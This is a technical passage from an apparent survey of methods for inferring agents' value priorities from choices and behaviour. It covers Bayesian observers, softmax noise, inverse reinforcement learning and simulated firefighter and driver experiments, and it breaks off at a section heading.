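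Random payoffs are useful because different motives often lead to the same choice. Suppose someone prefers three points each to four for herself and one for the other player. She may weight both payoffs equally, or she may care little about the other player's payoff but dislike being ahead. A choice between three points each and two for herself with five for the other player would separate these explanations. If she weights both payoffs equally, she should take the second option, since it gives seven points in total instead of six. If she mainly dislikes being ahead, she should take the first, since she is not ahead in either option and the second gives her one point less.

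The prior is a bell curve for each parameter, with the four weights limited to between −1 and 1. The observer divides the range of each parameter into a grid, calculates how likely the observed choice is at every grid point, and multiplies by the prior. This works well for two weights, where a 21-by-21 grid has 441 points, but with seven parameters, even nine values each give 4.8 million points. For larger models, Stanley and colleagues use a particle filter, which tracks a weighted sample of points instead of the whole grid. In simulations with up to nine parameters, the correlation between its final estimates and the grid's was always above 0.993.

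The researchers also checked whether the method recovers weights they had set themselves. They paired simulated choosers with simulated observers in 945 combinations and ran 24 games for each. By the last game, the observers' estimates of altruism correlated with the true values at 0.886. In the last three games, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.95 for the least noisy third of choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the noisiest third.

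### Continuous weights or a few types

An observer could also sort agents into a few types, such as selfish, altruistic and competitive. Stanley and colleagues tested whether people do this. In their first experiment, 83 participants repeatedly watched four computer-controlled characters make choices and predicted what each would do next. One character maximised the joint payoff, one its own payoff, and one its lead over the other player, while the fourth always chose less for itself. A single choice rarely identified the character. For example, three of the four would take an option that gave them four more points and the other player two more.

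The researchers scored each model by its loss, the sum of −ln p over all predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to what the participant predicted. A lower loss is better. The right-hand column below converts the loss into a typical value of p (the geometric mean), assuming that every participant made all 160 predictions.

| Model of the participants | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
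| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 | 0.65 |
| Best model with a few types | about 8,470 | 0.53 |
| Fixed prior, no learning | 10,684 | 0.45 |
| Last choice only, no memory | 12,058 | 0.40 |
| Two types, good and evil | 14,640 | 0.33 |
| Altruistic, selfish and competitive types | 16,905 | 0.28 |

The best model with a few types came from a search through more than 15,000 such models, including every combination of three or four types on a grid of 25 points. The Utility Bayesian Model outperforms it by a large margin, and Stanley and colleagues report similar results from running their own model on the same coarse grid.

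Some of the other comparisons are less impressive than they look. A model that gave every prediction a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 9,205, so the models without learning or memory did worse than that. The two named typologies at the bottom used fixed priors, whereas the researchers fitted the Utility Bayesian Model to each participant and scored it on the same predictions they had used to fit it.

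The experiment is evidence about how people infer priorities, but it doesn't settle how an artificial observer should. For an artificial observer, the case for continuous weights is mostly mathematical. If a weight has a prior probability of zero, no behaviour can raise that probability, so an observer that considers only weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 can never conclude that a driver's weight is 0.67. With a flat prior over all weights from 0 to 1, one highway trip lowers the probability that the driver puts efficiency first from 0.50 to 0.34, and further trips can narrow the estimate to any weight in that range. Types are easier to compute and explain, and with only two or three observations the loss of precision may not matter. Stanley and colleagues accept that types might work better when information is scarce.

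### How many terms the function needs

In the second experiment, 73 students played against each other in groups of four to eight, alternating between choosing and predicting, with about 120 responses each. Stanley and colleagues used the data to compare 526 utility functions, which they generated by switching 17 features on or off. They ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which doubles the loss and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower is again better.

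The winning function has seven parameters: the four weights, plus separate exponents for one's own payoff, the other player's payoff and inequality. It beat the next best function by 17 points. Removing altruism made the score about 442 points worse, and merging envy and guilt made it about 233 points worse. The best of six established functions from economics and psychology ranked 255th.

The ranking probably favours complexity too much. The BIC penalty counts seven parameters for the winning function, although the researchers fitted a separate set for each person. If the penalty covered every person's set, functions with two to four parameters would win on the same losses. The extra parameters also make the weights harder to estimate. In simulations with 60 games per chooser, the correlation between true and recovered parameters averaged 0.89 for the best two-parameter function but only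 0.63 for the seven-parameter one. In the larger function, the correlations were still 0.83 for self-interest and 0.86 for altruism, but they were below 0.4 for two of the exponents. An observer who mainly wants those two weights can therefore use the larger function, but shouldn't rely much on one person's exponents.

The best-known result is that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. Stanley and colleagues calculated this after leaving out people with a negative weight on either payoff, including the third of choosers who had a negative weight on the other player's payoff. The figure of nine is also an average of individual ratios, so a few people with almost no altruism can raise it a lot. For example, someone with a weight of 0.8 on their own payoff and 0.02 on the other player's has a ratio of 40. On average, the people included gave 75.5% of their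 combined weight to themselves, which corresponds to a ratio of about three to one.

The exponent averaged about 0.83 for one's own payoff and 1.34 for the stranger's, so large gains to the stranger count for more than their weight suggests. With these exponents, a ratio of nine to one for a gain of one point falls to about four to one for a gain of four points. Most choosers also disliked being ahead, which is another reason to give. The nine-to-one figure describes one term of a particular function and shouldn't serve as a general exchange rate between oneself and others.

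### Where the prior comes from

The prior matters most when the observer has seen few choices. Suppose a survey of commuters suggests probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three weights in the route example. After the observer sees one highway trip, these become 0.17, 0.41 and 0.42, so a high weight on efficiency is still the most likely. With equal prior probabilities, that weight was the least likely after the same trip.

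The obvious source of a prior is data on similar agents, and Stanley and colleagues suggest using the weights fitted in one study as the prior for the next. This requires both studies to use the same utility function and units, and the new agent to resemble the old ones. Students playing for points with strangers, for example, may not resemble drivers in traffic.

Observers can also assume that others are like themselves, though the participants apparently didn't. The correlation between their own weights and the weights they initially expected of others was 0.06 for self-interest and 0.03 for altruism, neither significant. Their expectations weren't very accurate, however. They expected other people to mind being behind more than being ahead, whereas the choosers minded being ahead more, with average weights of 0.26 on guilt and 0.02 on envy.

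When the source of a prior is doubtful, the observer should spread it widely. In the simulations, observers with wider priors moved towards the chooser's true altruism sooner, because they needed less evidence to revise their initial estimates. However, a few unrepresentative choices can also move them further in the wrong direction.

### How noisy to assume the agent is

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature infers too much or too little from each choice. The table shows two drivers who both put a weight of 0.2 on efficiency. The first chooses noisily, with a temperature of 1, and takes the highway on 64% of trips in the long run. The second has a temperature of 0.2 and takes it on 95%. Each makes ten trips with no roadworks, and the observer again starts with equal probabilities.

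| Driver's real temperature | Trips | Temperature assumed | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 highway, 4 city | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 6 highway, 4 city | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 10 highway | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 10 highway | 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

An observer that assumes the correct temperature rightly learns almost nothing from the noisy driver's ten trips. One that assumes too little noise practically rules out the true weight, because it treats the four city trips as deliberate. More data makes this error worse, and after 100 trips, 64 of them on the highway, this observer would assign a probability of 0.999 to w = 0.5.

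Assuming too much noise can leave the observer less certain than it should be, as in the last row, but it can also lead to a confident mistake. A driver with a weight of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.2 takes the highway on about 78% of trips. An observer that assumes a temperature of 1 can't explain such consistent behaviour with a weight of 0.5, so it infers a more extreme weight. After 100 trips, it would give w = 0.2 a probability of 0.997.

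The remedy is to estimate the temperature together with the weights. Repeated choices between the same two routes aren't enough, because a noisy driver with a low weight on efficiency and a steadier one with a higher weight can take the highway equally often. Varying the travel times helps because the point at which the driver switches routes depends on the weight, while the temperature determines how abrupt the switch is.

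Stanley and colleagues fitted a temperature for each participant in each role. It averaged 0.97 for choosers and 1.96 for predictors. The predictors' figure combines how random they thought the chooser was with how random their own predictions were, and the researchers had too little data to separate the two, so the difference doesn't establish that people expect others to be noisier than they are. Even a well-estimated temperature accounts only for random mistakes. If a driver wrongly believes that the highway is faster, he will make the same mistake every day, and a softmax model will fit it as a preference.

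### Combining choices with stated reasons

Some agents can explain their choices. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 gave a written reason for at least one option. Annotators had marked the values in each reason, and the researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

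To estimate priorities from choices alone, Liscio and colleagues first made a table of which values were relevant to which options. They counted a value as relevant to an option if it appeared in at least 20 of the reasons given for that option. For each participant, they then added up the points given to the options relevant to each value and ranked the values by their totals. To estimate priorities from reasons alone, they counted how often the participant mentioned each value.

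They also tried three ways of combining choices with reasons. The simplest uses reasons only to break ties in the ranking from choices. The second compares reasons across options. If someone supports one option for leadership and another for self-determination, it treats self-determination as irrelevant to the first option and leadership as irrelevant to the second. The third corrects the table when someone's reason includes a low-ranked value but not higher-ranked ones. It treats the higher-ranked values as irrelevant to that option for that person.

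In one of their illustrations, a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Suppose she writes a reason only for the third option, which leaves energy policy to the market, and that reason mentions only leadership. The third method removes that option's 30 points from cost-effectiveness and cooperation.

| Value | Points from choices alone | Points after the correction |
|---|---|---|
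| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Cooperation drops from second place to fourth, and cost-effectiveness now ties with nature and landscape. The correction relies on a view Liscio and colleagues take from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that people who value something will treat it as a reason when deciding. If a value influenced a choice, it should appear in the person's explanation. But people leave out what seems obvious, and a participant who has mentioned cost once may not repeat it for every option. The researchers also acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices come from intuition instead of reasoning, and say they are not trying to model individual moral decisions. If Haidt is right, people may come up with their stated reasons after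 they choose.

Two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a combination of all three methods matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Reasons alone did almost as well as the combination, so the choices added little.

This doesn't show that choices are poor evidence of priorities. The table of relevant values linked cost-effectiveness to all six options, so the choice-based method ranked that value first for every participant, however they divided their points. A better table would have made the method a stronger competitor. The two evaluators also agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

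When choices and reasons disagree, an observer can combine them by treating the reason as a second observation and multiplying by its probability too. Suppose the driver who took the highway explains that she was in a hurry, and the observer thinks that drivers with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would say this with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The posterior changes from 0.45, 0.37 and 0.19 to 0.21, 0.43 and 0.36. If the observer thinks that people are equally likely to say this whatever their priorities, the posterior doesn't change. Realistic values for these probabilities are difficult to find because they require data on how well people's reasons match their priorities.

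When a person's choice seems to conflict with the reason they give, the observer can also ask them about it. Liscio and colleagues point out that the software may have misread the reason, in which case the person can correct the reading. The inconsistency may also be real, for instance because the person doesn't think an option serves the value that others associate with it. The person can then reconsider the choice or explain it further.

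Since asking everyone is impractical, the researchers proposed starting with the people whose two rankings differ most. They simulated this with the existing annotations in place of participants' answers, and used the corrected labels to train a language model that identifies values in text. The strategy did no better than picking people at random. It tended to select people who had written few reasons. Counting mentions leaves most of these people's values tied, and a ranking with so many ties differs greatly from almost any ranking based on choices, so a large difference often meant only that the person had written very little.

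## Estimating priorities from sequences of actions

The methods for single choices compare options by their own scores, but in a sequence, an agent may take an action only because of what it makes possible later. Suppose the highway route in the earlier example begins with a queue on the slip road, which scores -0.8 on efficiency and -0.7 on sustainability. The first stretch of the city route scores -0.5 and -0.6. The slip road is worse on both values, so no positive weights can explain why an agent would choose it if we compare only these two stretches. For an agent with weights of 2 and 1, the slip road's weighted score is 0.7 lower than that of the first city stretch, but the rest of the highway route scores 0.9 higher than the rest of the city route.

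An action can also look like evidence for the wrong value. In the firefighter simulation, a firefighter who cares only about saving lives may prepare equipment first to stay fit for the rescue, because evacuating people from an intense fire with neither ready equipment nor good knowledge of the building injures the firefighter. An observer might take this preparation as a sign of professionalism, since preparing equipment promotes that value and slightly demotes proximity.

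When there are only two routes, the observer can avoid the problem by treating each whole route as one option. This isn't practical in the firefighter's case, because choosing among seven actions at each of 50 steps allows more than 10⁴² sequences. The observer needs a method that works step by step and still accounts for later consequences.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. In the classic version, which Ng and Russell set out in 2000, the observer assumes that the agent's policy is the best one for some unknown reward function, and looks for a function whose best policy produces the same behaviour.

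Ng and Russell also showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. For example, a function that scores every action at zero makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Later methods added a criterion for choosing among the candidates. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) notes in its overview of earlier work that one of these methods, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008), handles the ambiguity by maximising entropy, a measure of randomness, over the possible explanations. Among the ways the agent might behave that match its observed averages, the method picks the most random, which avoids assumptions the data doesn't require.

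With value scores as the quantities to match, the result is a softmax over whole trajectories. If G(τ) lists the totals of trajectory τ on each value and w lists the weights, then in an environment without chance

P(τ | w) = exp(w · G(τ)) / Σ exp(w · G(τ′)).

This is the choice model for single choices with the temperature fixed at 1. Nobody has to list the trajectories, because the observer can calculate the same probabilities one step at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s, counting everything that follows, and let V(s) be the value of being in s:

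Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The agent then takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The observer calculates Q and V by starting from the last step, where nothing follows, and working backwards. This procedure, called soft value iteration, also handles chance, since P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The observer therefore has to know how the environment responds to each action.

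### Learning only the weights

Many versions of inverse reinforcement learning fit a free-form reward function, often a neural network. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the grounding fixed and require the reward to be a weighted sum of its value scores. For the firefighter, this leaves two numbers to learn, and each has a name. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose starting weights between 0 and 1, and count how often the observed agent takes each action in each situation.
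2. Use the current weights to score every action in every situation, and compute the policy of an agent with those weights by soft value iteration.
3. Compute how often that policy would take each action in each situation over the same number of steps.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the two sets of frequencies, and return to step 2.

If μ(s, a) is the observed frequency, μ̂(s, a) the model's frequency and Rᵢ(s, a) the score on value i, the adjustment is

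wᵢ ← wᵢ − λ Σ [μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a)] Rᵢ(s, a),

where λ sets the size of the step. Multiplying frequencies by scores and adding them up gives an average total, so the sum is just the model's average total on value i minus the agent's. When the agent does better on a value than the model does, that value's weight goes up. The firefighter simulation has 8,400 combinations of situation and action, but the adjustment depends on them only through two totals.

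In the route example, a driver with weights of 0.67 on efficiency and 0.33 on sustainability and a temperature of 0.2 takes the highway on 58% of trips. The observer knows the temperature and starts with a weight of 0.5 on each value. With these weights, the observer's model predicts the highway on 78% of trips and average totals of -2.03 on efficiency and -1.38 on sustainability. The driver's average totals are -1.97 and -1.53. The driver does better on efficiency and worse on sustainability than the model predicts, so the observer has to raise the weight on efficiency.

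| Adjustments made | Weight on efficiency | Predicted share of highway trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 62% |

The steps shrink as the model approaches the driver's behaviour, and the weight settles at 0.67.

### Six simulated firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated firefighters. Across the six, the weight on professionalism rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, while the weight on proximity fell from 1 to 0. The researchers tested the algorithm with the true grounding and with the grounding they had learned from rated pairs, and ran each test ten times.

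With the true grounding, the algorithm recovered all the weights to three decimal places. With the learned one, no weight was off by more than 0.002. For example, for the agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it recovered 0.401 and 0.601. The researchers then repeated their test on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, this time using the recovered weights with the learned grounding. The predicted preferences matched the agent's true ones in 99.2 to 99.6% of cases.

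That last result is better than inverse reinforcement learning usually guarantees, because choices alone don't show how an agent ranks the alternatives it rejected. Here, the grounding provides scores for the rejected alternatives, so once the observer has the weights, it can rank those alternatives too.

The main caveat is that the experiment used exact frequencies in step 1, calculated from the simulated agents' policies, instead of counts from a sample of trajectories. This amounts to watching each firefighter forever. The experiment shows that the algorithm finds the right weights when the frequencies are right, but it doesn't show how much behaviour an observer needs to see.

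The observer also had the right choice model, because the simulated firefighters chose their actions by soft value iteration, the same procedure the algorithm uses to predict them. A different amount of noise would do little harm, since the recovered weights don't have to add up to 1. Doubling a firefighter's temperature would halve both weights and leave their ratio unchanged. A different kind of error, such as a habit of checking the equipment twice, could distort the ratio.

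### How much behaviour an observer needs

The published averages give a rough estimate of how many trajectories an observer would need to tell apart firefighter agents with different priorities. Over 1,000 trajectories, the agent that cares only about proximity averages 4.25 on professionalism, and the one that cares only about professionalism averages 4.91, so agents whose weights differ by 0.2 are only about 0.13 apart. The averages have a reported spread of about 0.04. If this is the variation between repetitions of 1,000 trajectories each, single trajectories vary by about 1.3. An observer using only the professionalism average would then need nearly 400 trajectories of 50 actions each for a gap of 0.13 to be twice the standard error. Using both values and allowing for how each fire started would reduce the number, perhaps by a lot.

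*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for methods in the maximum-entropy family, the squared error in the estimated parameters falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations. The proof measures error by how much it affects the fit to behaviour, so a combination of parameters that barely changes what the agent does can remain poorly estimated.

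The number of observations needed depends on how rational the agent is. According to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier theory on sample requirements assumed a perfectly rational agent, for which one observation in each situation is enough to determine the best policy. An agent that makes softmax errors must be observed repeatedly in the same situation before its usual choice is clear.

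An observer may not be able to see the agent act in every situation even once. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) proves that, even when rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on known features, an observer of a perfectly rational agent may need at least as many observations of the agent's policy as there are situations. The task there is to recover every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour exactly optimal, and one unseen action can change the answer. Estimating two or three weights from averages is less sensitive to missing observations.

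Rare situations matter because they may be the only ones in which two values conflict. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the chance of missing such a situation in the observed behaviour. If the agent can visit S situations, and each appears in a trajectory with probability at least p, the chance that N independent trajectories miss at least one situation is at most S(1 − p)ᴺ. For 100 situations that each appear in at least 5% of trajectories, 149 trajectories bring this chance below 5%.

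Much smaller samples can be enough to imitate an agent. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on three simulated robots with 10, 5, 3 and 1 demonstrations. With one demonstration, the learned policies earned about 91%, 84% and 75% of the reward they earned with ten. These figures measure the policies' performance, which can be good even when the inferred weights are wrong.

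An observer can also save effort by choosing which situations to watch. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that can see the same expert in several environments where actions have different effects. The observer first cycles through all the environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks the ones that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, this significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Someone observing commuters could similarly watch on days with roadworks instead of watching additional ordinary mornings.

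### Learning the value systems of a group

When each agent provides little evidence, an observer can pool evidence from similar agents. In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simultaneously learn a shared grounding, several sets of weights and an assignment of each agent to one of those sets. They also learn a policy for each group. The evidence includes reports as well as behaviour, since each agent compares pairs of trajectories and reports which it prefers overall and which better promotes each value.

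The method alternates between two steps. It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best reproduce that agent's overall preferences, then adjusts the grounding and each group's weights to fit the answers of the agents involved, giving priority to the grounding. It merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

Two measures describe the grouping. Representativeness is the share of an agent's comparisons that its group's weights reproduce, averaged over agents. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Using more groups usually fits individuals better but makes the groups harder to tell apart, so the method searches for a low value of (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

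The full version, SVSL-P, also collects new comparisons as it learns, by running its current policies in the environment and having agents compare the resulting trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared it with SVSL, which uses only a fixed set of comparisons, and with PbMORL, an existing method that learns a grounding and a policy for any set of weights. PbMORL doesn't form groups, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced weights and assigned each agent to the best match.

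They used two simulations. One was a smaller firefighter environment with 400 situations and five actions, where 15 agents shared five sets of weights. In the other, a car crossed a road grid while balancing achievement (reaching its destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps), and 28 agents shared 14 sets of weights. The table gives averages over ten runs on comparisons held back for testing. It lists coherence, the agreement between the learned grounding and the agents' own, for each value in turn, with professionalism then proximity for the firefighters, and achievement, safety, then comfort for the car.

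| Simulation | Method | Groups found | Representativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| Firefighter | PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.86, 0.92 |
| Firefighter | SVSL-P | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Car | SVSL | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.78, 0.68, 0.63 |
| Car | PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.88, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Car | SVSL-P | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.89, 0.88, 0.75 |

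SVSL-P represented the agents best in both simulations, though its lead over PbMORL in the car simulation was small. It also found far fewer than the 14 sets of weights that the cars had. Agents with different weights may agree on nearly every comparison, which makes this failure less serious. The two most similar groups it kept disagreed on only about 5% of pairs in the firefighter simulation and 4% in the car simulation.

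In the firefighter experiment, SVSL reproduced 91.5% of the agents' preferences, but the policies based on its learned rewards were incompetent. The most an agent could lose by following the learned policies instead of the best ones was 46.7 for SVSL, 1.24 for PbMORL and 0.17 for SVSL-P. An observer that wants to predict what an agent will do should therefore test its estimate on behaviour, not only on comparisons.

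The follow-up questions that improve the method's results are also its biggest practical problem, because there are so many of them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list settings for the firefighter simulation that imply 400 rounds of questions, with 11 of the 15 agents comparing 300 pairs of trajectories in each round. That is 1.32 million comparisons, or about 88,000 per agent, and each comparison requires three judgements. Simulated agents can answer instantly, but the researchers acknowledge that the number of questions would have to be far smaller in real applications.

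An observer limited to behaviour could use the same alternating steps with trajectories as the evidence. Given a grounding, it would assign each agent to the group whose weights make that agent's trajectories most probable, then re-estimate each group's weights from its members' pooled trajectories. The estimate for a driver seen only twice would then draw on many similar drivers, but it would miss whatever sets that driver apart from the group.

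### Minimum standards and strict rankings

All the simulated agents in these experiments act on a weighted sum of their values. In the societies paper, every agent follows a policy that is optimal for some set of weights. Agents that combine their values differently can behave in ways that no weighted sum would produce.

A driver might refuse any route that scores below 3 on safety and take the most efficient of the rest. The table shows three routes and their total scores under three pairs of weights, with the efficiency weight listed first in each pair.

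| Route | Efficiency | Safety | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ring road | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Back road | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The driver rules out the bypass and takes the ring road. With weights that add up to 1, the ring road always totals 4, while the better of the other two routes always totals at least 5. The ring road therefore never has the highest weighted sum, even though neither of the other routes beats it on both values.

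The maximum-entropy method gives no sign of a problem. If a is the weight on efficiency and b the weight on safety, the bypass scores 6a − 4b higher than the ring road, and the back road scores 6b − 4a higher. These differences add up to 2a + 2b, so any positive weights give the ring road a probability below one third. The best fit is zero for both weights, which makes all three routes equally likely. After a thousand trips on the ring road, the observer would conclude that the driver cares about neither efficiency nor safety. If the algorithm allowed negative weights, the observer would conclude that the driver dislikes both.

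A driver may rank safety strictly above efficiency, rather than only requiring a minimum level of safety. This driver takes the back road, and uses efficiency only to choose between equally safe routes. A weighted sum can imitate this as long as safety gets more than half the weight. If a new route opens that scores 10 on efficiency and 9.9 on safety, the driver still takes the back road, but the weighted sum must now give safety more than 100 times the weight of efficiency to match that choice. For any fixed list of routes, some ratio is large enough to reproduce the driver's choices. If the estimated ratio keeps climbing as the observer sees choices between routes with smaller and smaller differences in safety, a strict ranking is probably the better description.

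Two agents that put the same value first can still act differently if one weighs its values and the other ranks them strictly. In the original route example, an agent with weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability takes the highway. An agent that ranks efficiency strictly above sustainability takes the city route because it is faster. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that some other models of value systems assume this kind of strict ranking.

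To tell a minimum standard from a strict ranking, the observer needs to see a choice between routes that all meet the standard. If a new route scores 3 on efficiency and 9 on safety, the driver with the minimum standard stays on the ring road, while the driver who ranks safety first takes the new route.

Behaviour from several agents can help reveal a constraint. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) models experts who share the same features of situations and actions but have private weights. If drivers with very different weights all avoid the bypass, a shared rule against it is a more plausible explanation than a shared dislike.

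A model can represent such agents and keep its weights readable by letting the weights depend on the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest this for drivers who generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. They also consider replacing the weighted sum with a neural network, which could represent more complex preferences but would be much harder to interpret.

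Some constraints come from outside the agent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent norms through the consequences of actions, so breaking a rule may lead to a situation in which someone has detected and punished the violation. A driver may keep to the speed limit on an empty road only to avoid a fine from a speed camera. If the observer's model of the road leaves out the fine, the algorithm will attribute the driver's slowness to a concern for safety.

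## When several sets of priorities explain the same behaviour

An observer who knows how an agent makes its choices and sees everything it does can still get its priorities wrong. In the Shanghai road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated a driver with weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The algorithm that had recovered the firefighters' weights returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447 for this driver. Both sets of weights lead to the same routes from every starting point, except where routes are equally good.

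The recovered weight on sustainability is above zero, although this driver doesn't care about sustainability. The recovered weight on comfort is almost as large as the one on efficiency, although the true weight is only half as large. The table shows this driver and four others, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column gives the share of random pairs of trips for which the recovered weights match the driver's preference.

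| True weights | Recovered weights | Sustainability plus efficiency, true | Sustainability plus efficiency, recovered | Preferences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 0.67 | 0.595 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 0.33 | 0.305 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 0.67 | 0.682 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 1.00 | 0.983 | 98.1% |
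| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 0.66 | 0.649 | 98.3% |

The algorithm gets the combined weight of sustainability and efficiency roughly right but often divides it wrongly between the two. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so a route that is good for one is usually good for the other. On average, the driver who cared only about sustainability used only about 2% less fuel per trip than the one who cared only about efficiency, and took about 1% longer.

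The correlation is imperfect. Over the same length, a tertiary road uses less fuel than a primary road (7 versus 12) but takes much longer (50 versus 14.29). A choice between two such roads could show which value a driver puts first, but evidently few of the drivers' best routes depended on such a choice.

The drivers also never made mistakes, so a change in their weights had no effect on their behaviour until it was large enough to make a different route the best. The firefighters chose with some randomness, so even a small change in their weights shifted how often they took each action. With the drivers, the algorithm stops adjusting the weights once the predicted and observed frequencies match, and it returns whichever compatible weights it has reached.

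More trips on this network would not help, because the algorithm already had the driver's complete policy, and even unlimited trips could reveal nothing more.

### What behaviour leaves open

Ng and Russell's term for this problem, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem on which reward functions fit an observed policy. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

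(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each situation, and the discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between situations when the agent follows its policy or takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation if it keeps to its policy. The inequality means that the agent can never do better by switching to action a for one step.

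Each inequality rules out some reward functions and leaves a region of others. When the reward is a weighted sum of known value scores, the inequalities become limits on the weights. In the original two-route example, if a driver who never errs takes the highway, the weight on efficiency is at most 0.73. Another highway trip under the same conditions gives the same limit.

Some of the remaining ambiguity concerns only units and added constants, as with groundings. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial, because it makes no difference to behaviour in any environment. The road network is an example of what they call experimental unidentifiability, which is more serious because the reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some others.

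Softmax agents give away more, since their choice frequencies show how much they prefer one action to another, but their reward functions remain ambiguous too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every reward function that produces a given softmax policy π has the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ is the temperature. The observer can choose any number v(s) for each situation, and the formula gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed behaviour. The number v(s) then turns out to be the value of being in that situation, counting everything that follows.

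The firefighter simulation has 1,200 situations and seven actions, so a free-form reward function has 8,400 scores. The probabilities of the seven actions add up to 1, so the policy gives six independent numbers per situation. That makes 7,200 in total, which leaves 1,200 scores that can be chosen freely.

Behaviour shows only the combined value of an action's immediate reward and what follows from it. A driver who joins the queue on a highway's slip road may like slip roads or may put up with this one to reach the highway. If the observer adds 0.5 to the reward for the slip road and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for the next stretch, every route's total stays the same (ignoring discounting), and so does the driver's predicted behaviour.

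A fixed grounding removes most of this freedom, because the slip road's scores are then known and only the weights are unknown. The theorem implies that two sets of weights are indistinguishable in a softmax driver only if switching between them changes the total score of every route from a given start to the destination by the same amount. That happens, for instance, when fuel use is exactly proportional to travel time. If every stretch scores 0.8 times as much on sustainability as on efficiency, weights of 1 on efficiency and 0 on sustainability give the same totals as weights of 0.2 and 1.

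In the Shanghai network the relation is only approximate, so an observer could in principle recover a softmax driver's weights, but only from very small differences between frequencies. Cao and colleagues warn of a similar difficulty in their own results, where errors in the estimated policy can make the answer unstable if the equations only just have a unique solution.

### What a second environment adds

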